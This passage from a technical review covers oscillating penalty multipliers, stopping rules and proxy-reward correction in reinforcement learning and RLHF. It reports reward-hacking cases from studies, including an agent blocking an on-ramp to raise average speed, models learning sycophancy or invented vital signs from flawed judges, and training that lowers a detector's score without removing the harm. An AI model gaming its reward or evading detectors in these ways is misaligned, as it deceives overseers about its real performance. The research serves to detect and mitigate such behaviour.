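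Friction can also be too strong. With r = 1 and very small steps, the swing disappears at p = 2, and the violation shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. At p = 20, the same reduction takes about 20 units.

### Slow, uneven and on-off prices

Some programs train the policy long enough between multiplier updates for it to settle. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), a paper on ride-hailing, analyses this case near the balance point. If raising the multiplier by 1 lowers the violation by s, and the multiplier's step size is ξ, each update scales the multiplier's distance from its balance point by 1 − ξs. For example, if s is 0.5, then with ξ = 1 the factor is 0.5, and the multiplier approaches the balance point from one side. With ξ = 3 the factor is −0.5, so the multiplier overshoots every time but by less and less. With ξ = 5 it is −1.5, and the overshoot grows. When the multiplier overshoots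 like this, each cycle takes only two updates, so the oscillation looks like a zigzag instead of a wave.

A penalty multiplier can also rise much faster than it falls. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) describes a constraint that requires a policy to be safe with probability 0.999. If the policy is safe only half the time at first, the violation is 0.499, and the multiplier rises quickly. But the probability can never exceed 1, so the slack is at most 0.001. Undoing one early step therefore takes at least 499 steps, during which the policy is more cautious than it needs to be. The paper's remedy stops or slows the accumulation while the violation is large.

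Choosing the best multiplier for the current policy at every step would not stop the oscillation, because the multiplier would jump between two extremes. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best multiplier λ minimises λ(d − c), where c is the policy's cost and d is the budget. It is therefore zero when the cost is below the budget and the maximum allowed value when the cost is above it. The paper instead uses a multiplier that changes continuously and can become positive before the average cost reaches the budget. On the HASARD visual tasks, this method earned a higher average reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping the average cost within budget.

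### PID control

Engineers have long used PID controllers, which combine a proportional term for the current error, an integral term for the accumulated error and a derivative term for how fast the error is changing. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised that an ordinary multiplier contains only the integral term, which is why it lags a quarter of a cycle behind the violation. They added the other two terms. The proportional term is the friction in the table above, and the derivative term raises the penalty when the constrained quantity is rising, even before it reaches the limit.

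They tested this on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals without touching hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, the level of violations oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the environments. Raising the multiplier's learning rate made the swings smaller and quicker until they disappeared, as the formula 1/√r suggests. However, the robots then earned less reward, apparently because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes. Adding a proportional term damped most of the swings and kept the reward high over a wide range of learning rates. In 2020 this was the best published trade-off between reward and violations on that benchmark.

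Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PID control adds settings to tune, has no theoretical guarantee and often does no better than the ordinary multiplier. They study a harder problem, in which a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state, so an overshoot in one state spreads to similar ones.

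Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, also find PID control too sensitive to its settings. Their controller estimates the disturbance that the changing policy causes and cancels it. It also sets the initial limit at the policy's current cost and tightens it gradually. They report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average cost, though typical reductions are smaller.

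### Why a good average does not cover the final model

Many classic guarantees for multiplier methods apply to the average of all the policies in a run, which developers rarely deploy. In the smallest case, the average of x over a full cycle is exactly 1, the correct answer, but x itself never settles there.

Using the average policy means storing every intermediate policy and picking one at random each time. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that this takes a lot of memory and can be dangerous, because an individual policy may violate the constraint badly. Suppose the cost limit is 25, half the policies have a cost of 10 and the other half have a cost of 40. The average is 25, so the mixture satisfies the constraint, but about half the draws exceed the limit by 15.

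Averaging the networks' weights does not solve the problem, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights and the averaged network need not have the average cost. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, rule out weight averaging for large language models. In practice, developers deploy the last policy or a selected checkpoint, so they need a guarantee for that policy (a last-iterate guarantee) or a direct measurement of it.

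### Optimistic updates and augmented Lagrangians

Recent methods with last-iterate guarantees mostly add some form of damping. An optimistic update changes the multiplier by the usual amount plus ω times the change in the violation since the previous step. If the violation is shrinking, the extra term is negative and slows the multiplier's rise. The changes in violation add up to the current violation minus the initial one, so the optimistic update in effect adds a proportional term with coefficient ω.

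An augmented Lagrangian instead adds c/2 times the squared violation to the loss itself. In the smallest case, the gradient of this term is c u, which again has the same effect as the proportional term. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that, for equality constraints, PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method visit the same solutions at every step, given matching settings and starting points. For limits such as "at most 1", their paths can differ, but they settle at the same solutions.

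They also prove that the oscillation near a solution vanishes once ω exceeds some threshold, and that a very large ω makes the problem badly conditioned, which can slow convergence. This is the trade-off between p = 2 and p = 20 in the smallest case. The threshold depends on the unknown solution, so ω needs tuning. The equivalence also no longer holds if the program takes several policy steps while the multiplier stays fixed, and they recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian for that case.

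Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy of an augmented Lagrangian method converges for small problems, where the program stores a probability for each action in each state, and for one simple family of larger policies. In a small grid world, their method converged smoothly while a standard multiplier method kept oscillating. Halving the permitted error multiplies the proof's bound on the number of gradient evaluations by 64, so convergence may be slow. On larger simulated robots, where the guarantee does not apply, the method performed about as well as established ones.

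For language models, Li and colleagues apply optimism to both the policy and the multiplier. They prove that the final policy converges to the optimum if the algorithm can set the probability of every answer directly. With a neural network, the policy reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. Their example of growing swings omits the KL penalty that such training normally includes. The curvature of that penalty damps the swings, so a real run may be more stable than the example suggests.

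### Fixed penalties

A fixed weight removes the feedback between the multiplier and the policy. Pandit and colleagues train language models with a penalty of λ times the violation, which applies only when the average harmfulness score is above its limit. The case for it is short. Let w be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty must do at least as well as the best policy that satisfies the constraint, which pays no penalty. Its penalty can therefore be no larger than its advantage in reward, which is at most w, so:

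violation ≤ w/λ

If rewards range from −5 to 5 and the tolerable violation is 0.1, a weight of 100 is enough. The paper's theorem would give 50, because it uses the largest absolute reward instead of the full range. The guarantee applies to the final policy and needs no averaging, but it assumes that training finds the exact optimum. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight that they do not derive from the bound. Human raters preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, but the method also included a new model for scoring harm, so the fixed penalty may not fully explain this result.

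A fixed penalty weight can also cause oscillation. In the simplest case, a weight of 2 and a step size of 0.1 keep x within 0.1 of the limit. With a weight of 100, one step over the limit moves x back by 9.9, and it needs 99 steps to return. Stooke and colleagues avoid such jumps by shrinking the policy's update when the Lagrange multiplier is large. A penalty on the squared violation is smoother, but x settles slightly above the limit of 1, at 1 + 1/K if the penalty's slope is K times the violation.

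Despite these problems, a fixed weight is often competitive. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty method because the multiplier version oscillated. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compares fixed and adaptive weights on two test problems with four random seeds each. The fixed weight did as well or better. The paper attributes this to the adaptive weight's sensitivity to noisy early estimates of how many candidates satisfied the constraints.

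### Losses set by an opponent

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images or other data, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. The generator's loss depends on how well it fools the discriminator, so the loss can change even when sample quality does not.

A common generator loss is −log D, where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to a generated sample being real. If the samples are perfect, the best discriminator outputs 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. But an untrained discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything gives the same loss on pure noise. If the samples then improve but the discriminator improves faster, D might fall to 0.3, and the loss would rise to 1.20. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) shows a successful run on simple data in which the generator's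 loss rose before levelling off.

The training dynamics of GANs resemble those of a multiplier. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) studies a GAN with one parameter per network. Simultaneous updates move the parameters further from the solution at every step, whatever the learning rate, while alternating updates circle it without converging. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) found that alternating updates also did better in full-sized image GANs, where they needed fewer iterations than simultaneous ones. Adding optimism helped only the simultaneous updates.

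GAN training therefore needs an outside measurement. For example, *Financial time series augmentation using transformer based GAN architecture* (2026) tracks two measures of the distance between real and generated data. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) propose a more general measure, the duality gap, in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*. They freeze the generator at a given point in the run and train the strongest discriminator they can against it. Separately, they freeze the discriminator from the same point and train the strongest generator they can against that. The gap is the difference between the two resulting values of the training objective. In theory, it is zero only when neither network can improve on its own.

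On simple data, the gap fell to zero in successful runs. In unstable runs it was large, swung widely and trended upward. One generator trained on handwritten digits produced only a single digit. Its gap was flat but above zero, so the failure was visible only in the curve's level. However, in later tests on two other types of GAN, *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) found that the original gap did not reflect progress, while a modified version did.

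### How to read the curves

The most useful plot shows the violation, the multiplier and an outside measurement of the target over the same steps. The penalty is harder to interpret because it is the violation times the multiplier. If the violation stays at 0.2 while the multiplier rises from 1 to 3, the penalty triples even though the policy's behaviour has not changed. A multiplier that peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the violation is a sign of the mechanism in the smallest case.

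The outside measurement needs several readings per cycle. If the cycle lasts 60 steps and the team evaluates every 50, the readings will trace a false wave of 300 steps, with several consecutive declines. Even with frequent readings, the earlier rule of stopping after two consecutive declines would often give a false alarm, because quality may fall during half of each healthy cycle.

The next check is whether the swing shrinks, stays the same size or grows over at least three cycles. A shrinking swing means the multiplier and the policy are settling. A growing swing means the step sizes or the damping are wrong, even if the true objective has not worsened yet. If the swing stays the same size, it helps to check whether the multiplier reaches zero in each cycle, since the lower limit of zero may be hiding growth.

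To see whether the target is drifting, the team should compare trough with trough, not a peak with the trough that follows it. This works well while the swing keeps its size. If the size changes, averages over whole cycles are safer, as these two invented runs show:

| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run A: largest violation | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Run A: lowest quality | 61 | 61 | 62 |
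| Run A: average quality | 68 | 68 | 69 |
| Run B: largest violation | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Run B: lowest quality | 61 | 60 | 58 |
| Run B: average quality | 68 | 64 | 60 |

Run A looks worse on the penalty curve, but its quality is steady. Run B's oscillations are shrinking while its average quality falls by 8 points. Its quality troughs show little of this fall because smaller swings bring them closer to the average. If each quality reading has a standard error of 2 points and there are six readings per cycle, the difference between two cycle averages has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a fall of 8 points is far more than chance would explain.

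A short experiment can identify the source of the swing. The team copies a checkpoint, fixes the whole penalty weight at its average over the last cycle, including any proportional and derivative terms, and continues training the copy. If the swing stops, the adjustments to the weight were causing it. The violation may still drift, because the fixed weight is unlikely to be exactly right, but it should no longer cycle. If the swing continues, something else is causing it, possibly a policy learning rate that is too high for a steep penalty, an opponent network, or the sawtooth that self-made targets produce. Lowering the policy's learning rate tests the first possibility, because a swing caused by steps across the limit shrinks with the step size.

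### What the shape of the curve cannot show

A smooth curve at the limit shows that the controller is holding the measured cost there. If the measurement misses a growing share of the harm, the true harm rises while the plotted violation stays at zero. Pandit and colleagues found that an earlier cost model responded to keywords. It gave 0.80, well into the unsafe range, to a harmless reply advising the user to call a locksmith. They warn that such a model can also pass harmful answers that avoid the keywords, so training could lower the measured cost by changing only the wording.

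Damping the multiplier doesn't solve two problems that arise because the constraint is usually an average over answers or episodes. The model can satisfy the constraint while always failing on some prompts, and Peng and colleagues estimate that a policy held exactly at an average limit exceeds it in roughly half of its episodes.

Oscillation alone does not show that the target is getting worse. In the simplest case, the oscillation continues forever around the correct answer. But oscillation makes the choice of checkpoint important, because two policies half a cycle apart can differ greatly in cost and quality.

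There is little evidence that an oscillating penalty predicts divergence from the target. The experiments with multipliers mostly use simulated robots and record cost and reward, which the training also uses. They therefore show how to control oscillation, but not how often it accompanies a decline in something the training does not measure. For language models, much of the support for the newer methods is convergence theorems. The closest evidence comes from Grnarova and colleagues' unstable GANs, where large and growing swings in the duality gap accompanied failure. But the duality gap is itself an outside measurement, and the data were simple enough for the researchers to know the correct distribution.

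## Decide when to stop and what to change

A stopping rule that does not measure the target during the run must rely on what the team already knows about the proxy's error. For noisy data, this can be the size of the noise. For reinforcement learning, it can be the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. A team without such knowledge needs outside measurements. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use evaluation scores and stop after two consecutive declines.

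Stopping only preserves the gains already made. To gain more, the team has to improve the proxy or keep the optimiser away from outputs that the proxy scores inaccurately.

### Stop at the noise level

Morozov's discrepancy principle is to stop a run at the first step where the residual is at most τδ, where δ is the size of the noise in the data and τ is a factor slightly above 1. The true solution's residual is the noise itself, so an estimate with a smaller residual has started to fit the noise.

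In the two-part example, the noise is 0.2, so with a factor of 1.1 the run stops once the residual is at most 0.22. This happens at step 31, where the estimate of the second part is 0.80 and the true value is 1. Step 40 would have been better, but picking it would have required knowing the answer.

*Choice of the Parameters in A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Bregman Iterated Variational* (2018) gives two inequalities that show why the factor τ is above 1. Both compare the noise-free readings the device would give for the current estimate and for the truth. Noise can account for at most δ of the residual, so while the residual exceeds τδ, these readings differ by more than (τ − 1)δ and the estimate still misses some of the real signal. When the rule stops the run, the readings differ by at most (τ + 1)δ, or 0.42 in the example. This is a weak guarantee for the unknown itself, because dividing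 by the device's sensitivity of 0.1 gives a maximum error of 4.2 for the second part, compared with an actual error of 0.20.

*Nonstationary iterated Tikhonov regularization in Banach spaces with uniformly convex penalty terms* (2014) studies a method that solves a penalised problem at every step. It proves that the error falls at every step before the one where the stopping rule ends the run. That last step may raise the error, so the paper suggests a variant that keeps the previous estimate.

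The rule depends heavily on the assumed noise level. These are the results for the two-part example, where the actual noise is 0.2:

| Assumed noise | Stopping step | Estimate of second part (truth: 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.90 |
| 0.05 | 169 | 2.45 |

Overestimating the noise gives up progress, but underestimating it can leave the estimate worse than the initial guess of zero.

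If people can repeat the measurement, they can estimate the noise from how much the readings vary. *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* (2018) uses this estimate to apply the discrepancy principle to the average of the measurements. Since the estimate will occasionally be far too low, the paper adds an optional emergency stop that depends only on the number of measurements.

The veto in the title is a theorem that, for problems of this kind, no stopping rule can work in every case without using the noise level. The two versions of the two-part example show why. Their loss curves are identical, but the noise-free run should continue to convergence, while the run with noise of −0.2 should stop at once. With an assumed noise level of 0.2, the discrepancy principle stops both runs after one step. This loses nearly all the possible improvement in the first run and prevents an error of almost 2 in the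 second. Benning and Burger list heuristic rules that need no noise level, such as the L-curve, which uses the corner in a plot of the solution's size against the residual. The theorem applies to these rules too.

The same reasoning works for a classifier. If 5% of the training labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would match only 95% of them, so one that matches 99% has memorised some of the mistakes. But the principle assumes that errors in the data are noise around the right value, so it doesn't protect against a reward model that systematically overrates long answers.

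### Stop when the proxy gains too little per unit of change

Karwowski and colleagues treat a policy as a point in a polytope. Their stopping rule compares each step's gain in proxy reward with the distance the policy moves. Let φ be the angle between the step and the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. The gain per unit of distance is then ‖R‖ cos φ, where ‖R‖ is the maximum gain per unit of distance.

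Nobody knows the direction of the true reward, but suppose it lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. In the worst case, it tilts away from the step, so the angle between them is φ + θ. The step lowers the true reward if that angle exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when:

proxy gain / distance moved < ‖R‖ sin θ

The theorem proves that meeting this threshold is both necessary and sufficient to ensure that no possible true reward gets worse.

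In the earlier two-dimensional example, the policy first moves straight in the proxy's direction and then follows a slanted edge. The gain per unit of distance is 1 on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second. These are the results for the two true rewards in that example:

| True reward | Actual angle | Assumed angle | Threshold | Final true reward | Best on the path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
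| x + 2y | 63° | 63° | 0.89 | 3 | 3 |
| x + 2y | 63° | 27° | 0.45 | 2 | 3 |
| x + y/2 | 27° | 27° | 0.45 | 2 | 2 |
| x + y/2 | 27° | 63° | 0.89 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the assumed angle is too small, as in the second row, the guarantee does not hold, and the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. If the angle is too large, the run is safe but stops early. At 90 degrees, it stops at the first bend in the path.

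If the gain per unit of distance only decreases along the path, as it does in steepest ascent, the rule also selects the best policy on the path for the worst possible true reward. With other optimisers, the rule may stop at a worse point, but the true reward still does not decline.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the small environments where they had measured how common declines are. It prevented every decline. Stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, and lost less when the proxy was close to the true reward. In about four-fifths of cases, the true reward would not have declined even without the rule. At the stopping point, typically only one of the possible true rewards is about to fall, and most would have kept rising. The researchers recommend the rule when avoiding a decline is essential.

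The rule also requires an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each state, which takes a lot of resources and is noisy in large environments. A team can estimate the angle by having experts judge the true reward on a sample of outcomes. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a team could also use the theorem to identify when a run needs more information about the true reward, then use that information to improve the proxy.

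### Refit the proxy on new answers

A reward model learns from answers the policy gave before optimisation, but optimisation then changes the policy's answers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that, judging by the reward model's training data, should not occur at that point. The reward model agreed with a stronger gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving supported answers, but only 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew during training.

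The usual fix is to collect comparisons between the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better answer to each. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model from scratch on these choices and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

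Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but a little remained after four rounds whatever the setup. For most setups, the gains diminished after the third round. Two choices mattered most:

- Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. A likely reason is that a model trained only on recent answers no longer recognises the faults of earlier ones, so the policy can return to them. The cost of training the reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds.
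- Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was robust, though it discards earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

The models were small and the labels were simulated, so the number of useful rounds may differ elsewhere. Refitting also depends on the labels measuring the target, so it cannot correct errors in the labels.

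### Label the answers that training would favour

New labels help only if they cover the proxy's mistakes. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge that is accurate on typical answers but overrates a few rare ones. A sample of the current model's answers will probably miss the overrated ones, which training will then make common.

Their bound on the damage shows what the labels must cover. After the team corrects the judge, the shortfall compared with training on the true reward is at most:

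C × V / (2β)

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the distribution the labelled answers come from, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. C is the largest factor by which training could make any answer more common than it is in that distribution. C is very large if the labels almost never cover an answer that training could make common.

Envelope sampling chooses the distribution with the smallest worst-case C. It starts from a model trained against the uncorrected judge. It then calculates the highest probability that training could give each answer if the judge's error stayed within set limits, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

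Suppose the judge-trained model gives three answers with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. In the simplest version, the method multiplies each answer's odds by a constant, here 20. Converted back to probabilities, these are 99%, 66% and 17%, or 54%, 36% and 9% after rescaling to sum to 100%. The rarest answer is now about nine times as likely to receive a label.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on 58 trivia questions for which a user had suggested a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and before training it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, so training against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. The error rate after training was still above 33% with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, but was 2.1% with 256 envelope samples. Covering all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope samples, compared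 with more than 14,000 ordinary ones. The ratio is close to 1/0.031, as expected if finding the wrong answers takes most of the samples.

A second experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness and therefore overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The researchers labelled eight notes, had another model revise the judge's instructions accordingly, and trained the note-writing model with DPO:

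| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised using ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised using envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality was barely higher than before training. A stronger language model supplied the labels and the quality ratings, so the experiment does not show what physicians would have thought.

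The theory assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge, but a team usually cannot verify this. The method also requires training or simulating a model against the flawed judge. A team whose run has already gone wrong has such a model, and labelling that model's answers is a reasonable shortcut. Dandapanthula and colleagues say the extra reweighting is needed when the judge overrates several kinds of bad answer by different amounts, because the most overrated kind would otherwise dominate the sample.

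*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that needs no new labels. It repeatedly finds answers that the reward model scores highly, then trains the model to lower those scores while still fitting the original comparisons. The method assumes that a high score unsupported by the comparisons is probably a mistake, so it would also lower the scores of an unusually good new kind of answer.

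### Correct a hand-written reward

Engineers often write a reward function by hand, find that an agent exploits it, and then edit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the editing. They keep the original reward and train a neural network to add a correction to it for each transition (a state, an action and the next state). In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward and ask whether its behaviour or a reference policy's is better. The reference policy can be mediocre because it only has to provide a contrast.

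One of their test problems is a small grid world in which an agent should water tomatoes. If the agent stands on a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered, and the proxy reward counts them as watered. Suppose standing on the sprinkler earns 10 points and actually watering the tomatoes earns 6, but a person prefers the watering run. Either raising the watering run's reward above 10 or lowering the sprinkler run's reward below 6 would fit this preference. But raising the watering run's reward would also reward every mediocre action in that run.

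The training loss therefore has two terms besides the usual one for fitting preferences. The first penalizes any correction to either run in a pair that the original reward ranked correctly. The second applies to pairs it ranked wrongly and penalizes only corrections to the preferred run, so the easiest solution is to lower the reward of the other run. Both penalties shrink over the rounds so that the correction can eventually take any form the data require.

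The other three tests simulated pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. In the traffic task, the original reward was average speed, and the agent learned to block an on-ramp so that other cars could not join. Two corrections were enough to beat every competing method in every task except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. The final policies beat the reference policy in all four tasks. The results are averages over three random seeds, and the preferences were simulated from the true reward.

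The method is most efficient when the original reward is too generous in a few places and right elsewhere. It still did best in the insulin task, even though the original reward there penalised good treatment because of its cost. However, optimisation of a repaired proxy also needs a limit. When the researchers optimised the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the pandemic and traffic tasks but eventually declined in the insulin task.

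In theory, once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is guaranteed only to be at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee requires noise-free preferences over every pair of possible runs.

### Cap each proxy where it stops helping

Some rewards combine several reward models, for example one for fluency and one for relevance. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) caps each model's score at the point where raising it further no longer improves the true objective. Lagrange multipliers adjust the weights during training to keep each score within its useful range.

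The right caps depend on how the reward models are related. Suppose two reward models both favour longer answers and give scores a and b, and the true quality is (a + b) − 0.1(a + b)². If either score is zero, quality peaks at 2.5 when the other is 5. Capping both at 5 would allow a total of 10, where quality is back to zero. Caps of 2.5 each would limit the total to 5, where quality peaks. Moskovitz et al. found that correlation between reward models strongly affects where their useful ranges end, so teams should measure the caps with all the models in use. The paper also describes a way to search for the caps during a single run.

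Capping relies on the target improving until the score reaches the cap, and the team needs outside measurements to decide where to set the cap. Individual answers can still exceed a cap on the average score, and the multipliers can oscillate, as they can in any constrained optimisation.

A softer alternative is to make further gains count for less once the score is high. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces an answer's score with the probability that the reward model would prefer it to a reference answer. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.50. Leads of 2, 4 and 6 points give 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998, so the first two points add 0.38 and the last two add less than 0.02. This greatly reduces the incentive to pursue extreme scores and needs no measured cap. However, it does not change the ranking of answers to the same prompt, so a bad answer with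 the highest score still ranks first.

### Keep the optimiser where the proxy is reliable

Dai and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and give every unsupported token the lowest possible value. This steers the policy back to the kinds of answer the reward model has seen, without lowering the scores of those answers. A KL penalty discourages all change, even within the region where the reward model works. Dai and colleagues' method assumes that good answers exist within that region, and it cannot correct the reward model's mistakes there.

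Gradient regularisation, which did better than a KL penalty in the experiments described earlier, relies instead on the assumption that similar answers have similar true quality. If the proxy gives two similar answers very different scores, it must therefore be wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a narrow peak of the proxy produces more such pairs than one on a broad plateau. The proof by Ackermann and colleagues covers continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, and they support the extension to text with experiments.

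At each step, the method computes the gradient at the current weights and again after a small move along it. It uses the difference between the two gradients to change the weights so that the gradient shrinks. In one setup, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but the whole step became only about 1% slower because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 1,000 steps, with a program checking the answers. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250 and then slipped to 14.3%, while accuracy on the easiest kept rising. With regularisation, accuracy on the hardest problems reached 16.2%, and overall accuracy was 57.6% rather than 54.8%. If a proxy is wrong over a broad region, regularisation could steer the policy towards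 the error, though the researchers did not see this happen.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r in situations the reference policy visits. They train the policy to perform well under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation.

To see how this works, scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, which here is the average ratio of the new policy's visit frequencies to the reference policy's, minus 1. The part of the change that the proxy does not explain has size √(χ² − P²), and in the worst case all of it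 lowers the true reward. This gives:

true improvement ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The table shows this lower bound for policies that all raise the proxy reward by one standard deviation (P = 1):

| Correlation r | χ² = 1 | χ² = 2 | χ² = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.52 | −1.43 |

In the first column, the policy changes only as much as the proxy gain requires, and the true reward is certain to improve. In the other columns, the same gain comes with changes that the proxy does not explain, and the true reward may fall.

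In five environments, including the four tasks above, Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that penalises distance from the reference policy. Theirs had better worst-case results and similar true rewards. A version for rewards made of known features also shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to, but it did less well when the true reward included features missing from training.

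The correlation is hard to choose. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return for each task. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and they are not estimates of the actual correlation. The bound also fails if the policy reaches situations that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation places no limit on the true reward there.

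### Keep warning signals out of the loss

Penalising a warning signal can remove the signal but leave the behaviour. Subtracting a detector's score from the reward creates a new proxy, which can rise either because the unwanted behaviour becomes rarer or because the detector misses more of it.

This applies to gradient regularisation too. In Ackermann and colleagues' run without regularisation, the gradient grew as reward hacking began, so its size could serve as a warning. Once training penalises large gradients, a small gradient is much weaker evidence that the model isn't reward hacking.

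Using a detector only to decide when to stop puts far less optimisation pressure on it, because the team is choosing between a few dozen checkpoints. The pressure returns if the team keeps changing the settings and rerunning until the detector flags nothing.

Once a team has used labelled answers to refit a reward model, good performance on those answers no longer shows that the model is right. The team should set some labelled answers aside before refitting and use them only for measurement.

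### Choose a response and a checkpoint

Rolling back means returning to an earlier checkpoint, usually the one with the best outside measurement. The highest of several noisy readings is partly due to luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each reading has a standard error of 2 points, the best reading will be about 3 points too high on average. The team should compare the top two or three again on new cases. If they still look equal, the earliest is the safer choice because it has been optimised least against the proxy.

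Continuing from that checkpoint with the same proxy and settings will probably lead to the same decline, so the team needs to change the proxy or the settings first. After refitting a reward model, restarting from the original model is the safer default, given Wolf and colleagues' results.

| Observed pattern | Response | Roll back? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proxy and the outside measurement both improve, even if the gap widens | Continue to the planned limit, but do not report the proxy score as quality | No |
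| The proxy improves while the outside measurement stays flat | Measure again with more cases, and stop if it is still flat | To the start of the plateau |
| The outside measurement falls by more than its noise | Stop, label answers from the declining checkpoints and refit the proxy | To the best confirmed checkpoint |
| The average holds steady but one task or constraint fails | Measure that part separately and add it to the objective | To the last checkpoint without the failure |
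| The residual reaches the noise level times the chosen factor | Stop | By one step, if each step is large |
| A penalty oscillates while quality averaged over whole cycles is steady | Damp the multiplier and continue | No, but measure cost and quality before choosing the final checkpoint |
| Self-made targets drift, or wrong majority answers take over | Stop and get targets from an outside source | To before the drift began |
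| A warning signal rises and there are no recent labels | Pause and label a sample of flagged and unflagged answers | Only if the labels confirm a decline |
| The decline returns after refitting | Set a lower limit, cap the proxy or replace it | To the best confirmed checkpoint |
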